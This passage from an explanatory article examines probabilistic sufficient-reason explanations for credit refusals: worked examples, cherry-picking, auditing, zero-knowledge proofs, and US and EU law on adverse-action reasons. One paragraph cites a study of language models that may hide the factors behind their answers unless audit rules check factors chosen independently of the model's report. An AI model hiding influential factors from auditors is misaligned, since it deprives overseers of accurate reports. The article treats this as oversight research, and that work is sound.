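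A feature's score is the number of points a refused applicant would gain if that feature changed. In each row, the last column gives the guarantee for an explanation that names that row's feature and all the features above it.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Score | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none named) | | | 75% |
| 3. Has missed a payment | yes | 3 | 93.75% |
| 4. Has a permanent job | no | 2 | 100% |
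| 2. Has a savings account | no | 1 | 100% |
| 5. Moved recently | no | −1 | 100% |
| 1. Owns a home | yes | −5 | 100% |

The model refuses 24 of the 32 possible applicants, so the empty explanation has 75% confidence. It refuses 15 of the 16 who have missed a payment.

### Two ways to shift the interval

Subercaseaux and colleagues define the tolerance symmetrically, with levels from δ − ε to δ + ε, but point out that the interval can be shifted down or up. For the customer, the algorithm runs with a target of δ − ε/2 and a tolerance of ε/2, so the levels go from δ − ε to δ. A lower level never requires more features, so she never gets more features than the minimum for δ. For the lender, the target is δ + ε/2 with the same tolerance, so the levels go from δ to δ + ε. This keeps the guarantee at δ or above, because a lower one would be misleading and could cause the lender legal trouble.

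With δ = 95% and ε = 5 percentage points, the customer's levels range from 90% to 95%. Any level up to 93.75% gives her one feature, the missed payment, and any higher level adds the lack of a permanent job. Three quarters of the interval lies below 93.75%, so she gets one feature in three draws out of four. The lender's levels range from 95% to 100%, so the lender always gets two features.

In this small model, the lender's explanation is as long as a strict sufficient reason. In the linear model with a hundred light features, it is much shorter. With a target of 95% and a tolerance of four points, the customer's explanation has 13 to 16 features and the lender's has 16 to 21, while a strict sufficient reason needs 51.

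The lender has to keep its tolerance below 1 − δ. With a target of 95% and a tolerance of ten points, half of its draws would be above 100%. No explanation can reach that, so the algorithm would name all five features for those draws.

The method that needs less computation would use one shared batch of samples and a fixed threshold of 92.5% for the customer and 97.5% for the lender. With about 4,200 completions, its failure probability stays below 1%, and the customer would get the one-feature explanation almost every time.

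The lender runs the algorithm in both cases, so it also has to describe the result correctly. If it uses the customer's interval but still promises 95%, the promise is false for the one-feature explanation, because the model approves one in sixteen of the people that explanation covers and a 95% promise allows at most one in twenty. The lender can avoid this by giving the actual figure, 93.75%, in its letter.

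### What the short explanation hides

The model approves only one person with a missed payment, a homeowner with a savings account and a permanent job who has not moved recently. The refused applicant already owns a home and has not moved recently. If she opened a savings account and found a permanent job, her total would be 5 + 1 − 3 + 2 = 5, and the model would approve her despite the missed payment.

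The one-feature explanation doesn't show her this. It includes only the missed payment, which she cannot undo, and the fact that the model refuses almost everyone who has one. The 93.75% figure is accurate for the whole group, but half of that group don't own a home and could not get a loan whatever else they changed. Among people who, like her, own a home, have missed a payment and haven't moved recently, the model refuses only 75%.

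The two-feature explanation is better but can still mislead her. She learns from it that the model will refuse her as long as she has both a missed payment on record and no permanent job. She may conclude that getting a permanent job would be enough. But with a permanent job and no savings, she would have 4 points, and the model would refuse her again.

She needs to know which changes would reverse the decision. In research on formal explanations, a minimal set of such changes is called a contrastive explanation. She has two of these. One is to remove the missed payment, and the other is to get both a savings account and a permanent job. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar applicant who would get the other decision, are closely related.

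In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that these changes and the strict sufficient reasons determine each other. Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every set of changes that reverses the decision. Otherwise, the applicant could reverse the decision without changing any feature in the reason, so the reason would not be sufficient. A set of features that overlaps with every reversing set of changes is also sufficient, because changing only the remaining features cannot reverse the decision.

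The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore the smallest sets that overlap with all the reversing changes, in the sense that no feature can be dropped. For this applicant, they must contain feature 3 and either feature 2 or feature 4:

| Changes that reverse the refusal | Strict sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| {3}: no missed payment | {2,3}: no savings, missed payment |
| {2,4}: savings and a permanent job | {3,4}: missed payment, no permanent job |

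The same rule works in the other direction, so a customer who knows both reasons can work out how to reverse the refusal. She has to make both reasons stop applying, either by changing the feature they share or by changing one feature in each. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. Here, features 2, 3 and 4 appear in both kinds. Owning a home and not having moved both count in her favor, so neither can help explain the refusal.

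A reason is easy to miss without this rule. Ignatiev and colleagues use a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "reads" for an item that is short, starts a new thread and has a known author. They call "short and new" the only sufficient reason, but "short and by a known author" is also sufficient, because the tree also predicts "reads" for short follow-ups by known authors. The rule finds both reasons, since the prediction changes if the item is long, or if it is a follow-up by an unknown author.

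The link is weaker when the guarantee is below 100%. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* looks for a probabilistic counterpart, in which the changes alter the decision with more than a given probability. Bassan and colleagues define a contrastive reason of this kind by letting its features vary at random while the others stay fixed. If the refused applicant's savings and job vary, the model approves her a quarter of the time. Yet the explanation that names only her missed payment includes neither feature and has a guarantee of 93.75%. An explanation with a high guarantee can therefore still miss a realistic way to reverse the decision.

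A lender can offer the changes alongside the reason with little extra computation. For a linear model, it can find the shortest set of changes by adding up the highest scores until they cover the missing points. Bassan and colleagues note that an algorithm can also find the smallest set in polynomial time for decision trees, even though finding a tree's smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard.

### Checking the guarantee before sending the letter

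Shifting the interval upwards protects the lender only if the algorithm succeeds. It can fail with probability γ and return an explanation whose guarantee is below δ. Making γ a thousand times smaller would make the published algorithm about a million times slower. Checking the finished explanation on new random completions takes much less computation.

The samples have to be new because the algorithm may have chosen this explanation thanks to a lucky estimate, and the same samples would repeat the error. Suppose the lender draws M new completions and sends the letter only if the share refused is at least δ + t, where t is a safety margin. If the true guarantee is below δ, the sample has to overstate it by more than t for the check to pass. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−2t²M). Setting it equal to γ gives

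M = ln(1/γ) / (2t²).

With a margin of one percentage point and γ = 0.001, the check takes about 34,500 completions. Reducing γ to one in a million only doubles this to about 69,000.

The check can also reject a good explanation if its true guarantee is only slightly above δ. By the same inequality, an explanation with a guarantee of at least δ + 2t passes with probability at least 1 − γ. A lender that promises 95% with a one-point margin could therefore set its levels at 97% or higher. If an explanation fails, the lender can add the next feature on the sorted list and repeat the check with new samples, dividing γ among the checks.

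Far fewer samples are enough when they all get the same decision. If the true guarantee were below 95%, the chance of 135 refusals in a row would be less than 0.95^135, or about 0.001. So 135 straight refusals certify a 95% guarantee with the same confidence as the 34,500 completions. Certifying a 99.9% guarantee this way takes 6,905 straight refusals.

For a linear model, a single sum can certify 100% confidence, which sampling can never do. Even with the best values for the features that {3,4} leaves open (a home, a savings account and no recent move), the total is 5 + 1 − 3 = 3, which is below the threshold.

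### Choosing among equally short explanations

The sorted list produces {3,4}, but {2,3} is just as short and certain. Both satisfy the definition, so a lender can choose between them. From one, the customer learns that she lacks a permanent job, and from the other that she lacks a savings account. A bank that sells savings accounts might prefer the explanation that mentions one, although opening an account would not be enough to get her the loan.

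The amount of choice depends on the target:

| Target | Shortest explanations of the refusal |
|---|---|
| 80% | missed payment (93.75%); no permanent job (81.25%); no savings (81.25%) |
| 90% | missed payment (93.75%) |
| 95% or 100% | missed payment and no permanent job (100%); missed payment and no savings (100%) |

At 80% confidence, the lender can leave the missed payment out of the explanation, even though removing that payment alone would reverse the decision. The omission would be more serious if feature 3 were the applicant's sex.

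*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have got it if she had earned 10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob's stated policy is to give the explanation with the fewest changes, which is the second one, but he withholds it.

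Bob could not do this with a strict sufficient reason. Changing Alice's gender alone reverses the decision, so every strict reason must include gender. This protection disappears once the guarantee can be below 100%, as the 80% row shows. The protection also covers only features that the model uses directly. If a model relied on a postcode that closely tracks ethnicity, the reason would include the postcode but not ethnicity.

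Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best one under the provider's own ranking. The ranking must include a fixed rule for ties, because otherwise there may be no single best explanation. They regard frequent ties as a sign that the ranking is too vague, though a tie is not evidence of cherry-picking. Ranking explanations by number of features produces many ties.

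They show how much this matters with a random forest trained on the Adult dataset. In their example, the provider secretly avoids explanations that involve sex, relationship or marital status. If he claims to choose the explanation closest to the person's data, an auditor with the full code can see that some of his explanations are not the closest. If he claims to choose the one with the fewest changes, his explanations for the first ten people look correct. The auditor has to check more cases to find a discrepancy, and the first 100 contain only eight.

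Cherry-picking is even harder to detect without the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other had to avoid the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run produced explanations with fewer changes on average. This happened because the method stops at the first valid explanation it finds, so a restricted search can find one with fewer changes by chance. They conclude that rules set in advance are a better safeguard than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

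A lender could commit to showing the smallest sufficient reason and, if several are equally small, the one with the highest guarantee. At 80%, the lender would have to name the missed payment. At 95%, two reasons would tie, and the lender could show both. The customer would then read three features instead of two and could work out every way to reverse the decision.

### Parties with opposed interests

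Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) also use the refused loan as their standard example in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for errors in a model, from adversarial ones, in which the two sides have opposing interests. A bank expects that a customer may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to give one she cannot contest. A loan refusal is often a single exchange, without the trust that might keep a person honest over many.

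They mainly argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose an explanation without saying anything demonstrably false. They say the bank can vary the explanation method, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and the reference data. In one test on the adult data, they used four methods to explain the same prediction by one model. One method gave the first feature a large role, while another ranked the ninth feature highest.

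Bordt and colleagues are writing about methods such as LIME, which score features or suggest changes. Sufficient reasons are less open to manipulation because each one is either true or false. Anyone with access to the credit score could show that "no savings and no permanent job" is not a strict reason, since the model approves a homeowner who has neither but has never missed a payment and has not moved. But the lender still has much of the freedom to shape an explanation, because it chooses the target, the tolerance and the population. In the earlier example, the guarantee for one explanation fell from 87.5% to 27.1% when the population changed to seasonal workers.

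They also question whether checking explanations is worthwhile. At best, an examiner can test whether an explanation is consistent with the decisions, and they think it would usually be better to test the decisions directly. This is a strong argument when the concern is discrimination, because a regulator with access to the model could resubmit refused applications with only the sex changed, without needing any explanations. But that test doesn't tell a customer why the model refused her, so it can't replace a correct explanation.

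### Auditing explanations from the outside

Customers might try to check a lender by pooling their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyzes how many letters they would need. The paper's auditor sees a random sample of people, with the decisions and explanations they received, but cannot submit new applications. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad. An explanation is bad if the share of exceptions among the people it covers exceeds a chosen limit.

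An auditor needs roughly 1/λ people, where λ is the share of the population covered by the explanation that applies to the fewest people. With substantially fewer, there are always some classifier and explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, even if the explanations are as simple as anchors. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with a number of people proportional to 1/λ, so the dependence on coverage is nearly exact.

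The lower bound assumes that at least one feature is continuous, such as income in exact amounts, so it does not strictly apply to yes-or-no forms. The difficulty is similar, though. If the features are independent and evenly split, each one that an explanation names halves the number of people it covers. To see 135 people who match a given explanation, an auditor would need about this many applicants:

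| Features in the explanation | Share of people covered | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 540 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 138,000 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 142 million |

Short explanations are therefore easier to check as well as to read. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that anchors can be auditable for tables with few features, but they are much more pessimistic about high-dimensional data. In one of their examples, with d features, any linear rule used as an explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers at most a share of 3^(1−d) of all people. With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion.

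They conclude that groups of customers cannot audit explanations for complex models and that an auditor needs more access. For sufficient reasons under the uniform distribution, it would be enough to let the auditor submit made-up applications. The auditor could fill in the open features at random and run the lender's check with 135 or 34,500 applications, however few real people match the explanation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies the trade-off more generally by training neural networks to act as auditors and varying how many of a model's hidden layers they can access, how many queries they can make and how large the auditors are.

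If the auditor tests only the features that a lender names, the lender can avoid scrutiny of a feature by leaving it out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyzes this incentive for language models that report which factors influenced their answers. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report removes the incentive to hide any, without increasing the total number of checks. Results for five language models were consistent with this, although the models followed the incentives reliably only when the rules were spelled out. A credit regulator could similarly test sex and age in some of its checks, whether or not the letters mention them.

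Even a successful audit of this kind shows only that the explanations match the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that an accurate explanation can still mislead, as it would if a lender always chose the reason that suited the lender.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A lender may refuse to give anyone access to its model because the model is a trade secret. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) offer a cryptographic alternative as a response to Bordt and colleagues. They also object to the audits that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied, because these leave the work to customers, who rarely have access to other people's explanations.

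In their system, the bank publishes a commitment before any applications arrive. This is a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, so the bank can't use one model for decisions and a fairer-looking one for explanations. With each explanation, the bank sends a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The proof lets the customer verify this without seeing the secret numbers in the calculation.

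LIME relies on random samples, which a bank could redraw until it liked the result. To prevent this, the bank commits to one random number, the customer sends another, and their sum determines the samples. A lender could draw the level δ* the same way.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units, and on forests of five or six trees. For standard LIME with 300 samples on a neural network, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to generate a proof. The proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes, and the customer could check it in about 0.12 seconds. Generating a proof took almost five minutes with a version that first looks for the nearest applicant with the opposite decision.

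Sufficient reasons might take less computation to prove. For a strict reason in a linear model, the bank would only have to prove that one total is below the threshold. For a 95% guarantee on a small neural network, it could prove that the model refuses 135 random completions, which is less than half the number of predictions LIME needs. This would certify the guarantee but wouldn't show that the explanation is as short as possible.

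A correct proof only partly answers Bordt and colleagues' objection, because the bank still chooses the method and its settings. *ExpProof* lets the bank commit to the settings in advance, so it can't adjust them for each customer, but it can still choose convenient ones at the start. If the explanations are sufficient reasons, the bank would have to commit to the target, the population and the rule for ties. Otherwise it could give two customers with the same data different proven reasons, {2,3} for one and {3,4} for the other.

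Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a bank can train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations, and the proof would then confirm that LIME's misleading output is correct. They suggest adding a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. It proves that the model came from running the stated training algorithm on a committed data set, without revealing the model or the data. This would rule out a training procedure with a hidden goal, but a model trained honestly on a bank's biased past decisions can still learn their bias.

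## Reasons for credit decisions under United States and European Union law

Subercaseaux and colleagues advise a lender to keep the guarantee at or above its target, because a lower one would be misleading and could cause legal trouble. The main United States and European Union rules on credit refusals do not require a guarantee. Under them, a lender is more likely to get into trouble for omitting an important reason or giving one that played no part in the decision. None of these rules mentions probabilistic explanations, so what follows about how they would treat one is inferred from their wording and is not settled law.

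### Specific principal reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses an application to give a written statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" (quoted in *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements Applicable to Credit*, a summary by the law firm WBK). The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and can either include the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that she has a right to them.

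Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, a lender must do more than cite internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. This rule excludes some explanations with a perfect guarantee. "Your score was below our minimum" names a single feature, and the lender refuses everyone who shares it, but it doesn't tell the applicant why her score was low. The empty explanation is also insufficient because it gives no reason.

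The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issues Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the regulation does not require a particular number of reasons, but giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The figure of four is guidance rather than a limit, and the commentary cites no research to support it.

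This guidance favors explanations with a guarantee below 100%. For the random forest on the German credit data, lowering the guarantee to 95% cut the average explanation from about 12 features to about three, few enough to fit the commentary's advice.

But Regulation B does not require the reasons to be even approximately sufficient. Suppose the linear model with one heavy feature and a hundred light ones scored risk, so that a lender refused applicants with high totals. The best four features would then have a guarantee of 65.8%, meaning that the lender would approve about a third of the applicants who share them. The lender could list those four features without disclosing this, and nothing in the commentary seems to forbid it.

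### Factors the lender actually used

The reasons must be true of the decision about this applicant, whereas a guarantee is about other applicants. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and a lender that used a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

An explanation can have a 100% guarantee and still violate Regulation B. For example, a lender that looks only at jobs could have refused the one past applicant with both a car and a pet. Since every past applicant with both was refused, an explanation that names the car and the pet would have a 100% guarantee among past applicants. It would still violate the rule because the lender scored neither.

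The same difference arises with automatic refusals. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, and an applicant with a bankruptcy also has a missed payment and no permanent job. If the lender's model would refuse anyone with a missed payment and no permanent job, even without a bankruptcy, then those two features together are a strict sufficient reason, and so is the bankruptcy alone. The commentary requires the lender to disclose the bankruptcy if that was the ground for the refusal.

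Some lenders first score an application and then have an employee review it. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but fails the review, the reasons the lender gives must come from the review, even if the scoring system considered the same factors. A sufficient reason for the whole process would show which features lead to a refusal, but not which stage the applicant failed.

Regulation B requires less than a sufficient reason provides in one respect, because a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, for example, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A sufficient reason always includes the applicant's value for each factor it lists, so she would at least learn which of her answers mattered.

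The ban on leaving out a principal reason also restricts a lender's choice among equally short explanations. With an 80% target, a lender could explain the five-feature credit score's refusal by citing only the lack of a savings account, which has a guarantee of 81.25%. Regulation B would forbid this if the missed payment was a principal reason. The commentary does not define "principal", but it describes acceptable ways to select the reasons.

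### Two official ways to select the reasons

In both methods in the CFPB commentary, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and selects the factors on which she is furthest below it. The average can be for all applicants or for those whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

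The table shows the results of both methods for the applicant who was refused under the five-feature credit score. The calculations treat all 32 possible applicants as equally common and totals of 5 and 6 as just passing. A negative shortfall means she is above the average.

| Factor | Her points | Shortfall, all applicants | Shortfall, just-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | −3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
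| Permanent job | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Savings account | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Recent move | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Home | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |

For this applicant, both methods rank the three factors that count against her in the same order as the feature scores of Subercaseaux and colleagues. The method that uses the average for all applicants always gives this order if half of all applicants have each feature, because the average is then halfway between the points for "yes" and the points for "no", which makes each shortfall half the feature score. Under the uniform distribution, the sorted list that gives the highest guarantee for each size is therefore also acceptable under the commentary.

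The definition of "slightly above" can affect the result. If only applicants with exactly 5 points count as just passing, the job and the savings account tie, each with a shortfall of 0.67. A lender that gave two reasons could then list either one second, after the missed payment.

In a real population, the shortfall from the average for all applicants is the feature score multiplied by the share of applicants who have the other value. Ranking features by such a product can select the wrong one, as in the earlier model with weights of 3 and 2.

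Suppose those weights are the points for a permanent job and a clean payment record, and the passing score is 3. Suppose also that 30% of applicants have a permanent job and 90% have a clean record. If an applicant has neither, her points fall further below the average for all applicants on the record than on the job. A lender that gives only one reason would therefore cite the record, although the job alone decides the outcome. Comparing her with applicants who just pass correctly identifies the job as the reason, because they all have a permanent job but no clean record, so she is 3 points behind them on the job and level on the record.

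A letter that gave both reasons would avoid the problem, as would a letter that gave all three for the applicant in the table. Both letters would stay within the suggested limit of four reasons. Choosing the reasons is harder when a model uses dozens of factors, and the commentary does not define when a factor stops being a principal reason.

### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, published on May 26, 2022, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. According to a law firm's alert, Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender may violate the Act by using a model so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone. In another circular, published in September 2023,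 the bureau warned lenders not to pick a reason from its sample forms unless that reason accurately reflects the actual one.

The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, on May 12, 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's online library. It was one of 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew together.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and neither the regulation's wording on reasons nor the commentary makes an exception for complex models. A lender with an opaque model therefore still seems to have the same duty, although it can no longer cite the withdrawn circular as the bureau's position. Whether the 2023 circular still stands also makes little difference, because the commentary itself requires a lender to disclose the actual reasons, even if how a factor such as the age of a car relates to creditworthiness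 is unclear.

A δ-sufficient reason could help such a lender, because sampling can find one without knowing how the model works internally. But it would show only that certain features make a refusal likely. The lender would still need to establish that those features were the principal reasons for this refusal, for example by comparing the applicant with others who were narrowly approved.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

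The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. The company lost in 2019. The Austrian court noted that it had told CK only that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had calculated her score.

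CK then tried to have the decision enforced, but Vienna's city council thought the company had already told her enough. She appealed to a Viennese court, which found clear signs that the information she had received was wrong. The information indicated a very good credit standing, even though the operator had refused her for a poor one. A court-appointed expert recommended that the company give her the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check this information.

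The Viennese court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. The CJEU's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court held that this gives them a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data.

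The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, so giving the formula the expert wanted would not have been enough. But a company cannot refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complicated.

The judgment therefore restricts the length of an explanation without setting a numerical limit. This could count against a strict sufficient reason with dozens of features, but an explanation can also be too short. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. An explanation that names only the missed payment leaves out four of the five features that the credit score uses. A lender could solve this by listing all the data it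 used and, separately, the few features that explain the refusal.

The Court also said that a national court could find it sufficient to tell a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This resembles a contrastive explanation more than a sufficient reason. The Court presented this form as one possibility, so others may be acceptable.

This suggestion fits the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. An applicant who knows that savings and a job could outweigh her missed payment can say more in an appeal than one who knows only about the missed payment.

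As in the United States, the explanation has to be true of the person's own case. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference between the favorable result it had given CK and the one that led to her refusal, if the Viennese court confirms that they differed. A lender could have a similar problem if it calculated explanations from a simplified copy of its model, for instance one with rounded weights, because the explanation would describe a calculation that had not produced the decision. The lender should at least check that the copy reaches the same decision for the customer, and then measure the guarantee on the original model.

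### Trade secrets and other people's data

A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country may not decide the question in advance for every case.

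Sufficient reasons might make this conflict easier to resolve. A single short explanation reveals little about a model, and an authority can check the explanation's guarantee by submitting made-up applications, without seeing the formula. But the authority cannot tell from this check whether the explanation describes the procedure the lender applied, so it might still have to inspect the model.

The judgment does not settle how a customer could verify an explanation herself. The Viennese court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for this, warning that companies could otherwise give false information. The Court's answer covers what a company must explain but includes no right to the expert's list or any other means of checking the explanation. The zero-knowledge proofs of Yadav and colleagues could fill this gap if they prove the relevant property of the model that made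 the decision.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's *AI Act* gives people a separate right to an explanation when a "deployer", such as a bank, bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly seriously, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except for systems that detect financial fraud.

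In a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) conclude that Article 86 of the AI Act applies somewhat more broadly than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. It can apply even if a human makes the final decision, as long as the system's output can substantially influence the result, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. They note that a 2023 CJEU ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA had already removed much of the need for the article. Under that ruling, a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender's choice depends decisively on it.

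The phrase "main elements" in Article 86 resembles the "principal reasons" of Regulation B, and Article 86 sets no maximum number either. A δ-sufficient reason could supply some of these elements, but it would not describe the system's role. If employees can overrule the model, the reason's guarantee does not apply to the bank's final decisions. For example, if the model refuses 95% of the applicants who match an explanation, and employees overturn one in ten of these refusals but none of the approvals, the bank refuses only 85.5% of these applicants.

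The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025), written before the Act was amended, gives it as August 2, 2026. In the summer of 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted an amendment that postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For systems on the high-risk list, including credit scoring, these sections now apply from December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment does not postpone, so on a literal reading the right has applied since the Act's general starting date, which is still August 2, 2026.

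Article 86 appears to have little or no effect on credit decisions yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is doubtful whether a credit model can be a "high-risk AI system" under Article 86.

The other provision is Article 111(2), which appears in its amended form in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the chapter's starting date, the Act applies to operators only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. For credit models, that date appears to be December 2, 2027, so a bank that keeps using its present model unchanged might stay outside Article 86 even after then. Systems intended for public authorities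 are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030.

On the most plausible reading, an applicant refused credit by a private bank in December 2026 cannot yet rely on Article 86. She can rely on the GDPR if the decision was automated or depended decisively on an automated score. If an employee made the decision and the score was only one consideration, she may have neither right. Even if a court preferred the literal reading, few people would know to use Article 86, because banks' duty to tell customers that they use a high-risk system has been postponed.

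### Exceptions and stated percentages

Suppose a bank in the United States sends a customer a refusal letter that names a missed payment as the principal reason and gives no confidence percentage. If the bank later approves someone else who has missed a payment, that does not make the letter false, because the bank gave reasons only for her refusal and did not promise to refuse everyone like her. Under Regulation B, such exceptions therefore mostly affect the customer, who may overestimate how much the missed payment hurts her chances and not apply again.

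If the letter adds that the bank refuses 95% of applicants with a missed payment, the bank must be able to support that claim about other applicants. A percentage cannot replace the reasons under any of the three rules. But if the true figure is 93.75%, the customer could argue that the bank deceived her, even if it gave the correct principal reasons. The GDPR also requires the explanation to accurately describe the actual procedure, so a wrong figure could count against the bank under that law.

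The warning by Subercaseaux and colleagues is justified here unless the error is small enough to disappear in rounding. A bank can aim above its target, as they suggest, or report the guarantee it measured and the population it used. Reporting the measured figure protects more directly because it also prevents the bank from understating the guarantee.

Neither precaution helps if the bank leaves out a principal reason. In the table above, both official methods rank the lack of a permanent job ahead of the lack of savings. A letter that listed only the missed payment and the lack of savings could therefore violate Regulation B, even though those two reasons together have a 100% guarantee.

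The failure probability γ can also create legal risk. A bank that sends 100,000 refusals a year and accepts a failure probability of 1% should expect up to 1,000 explanations to lack the promised property. Each customer is entitled to a correct explanation of her own refusal, so a low average error rate does not obviously excuse the bank. The CFPB commentary protects a lender from some mistakes by a third party that sends notices on its behalf, but only if the lender gave the third party accurate information in time and has reasonable procedures to prevent violations. This protection would not cover a faulty explanation that the bank's own algorithm produced.

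In the European Union, exceptions could be a greater risk for the bank, because the explanation has to enable the customer to contest the decision. If half of the applicants who share her features and also have a savings account get a loan, a short list that omits this might not meet this requirement, even if the percentage given with it is accurate. The bank could reduce the risk by adding the smallest changes that would have reversed the refusal.
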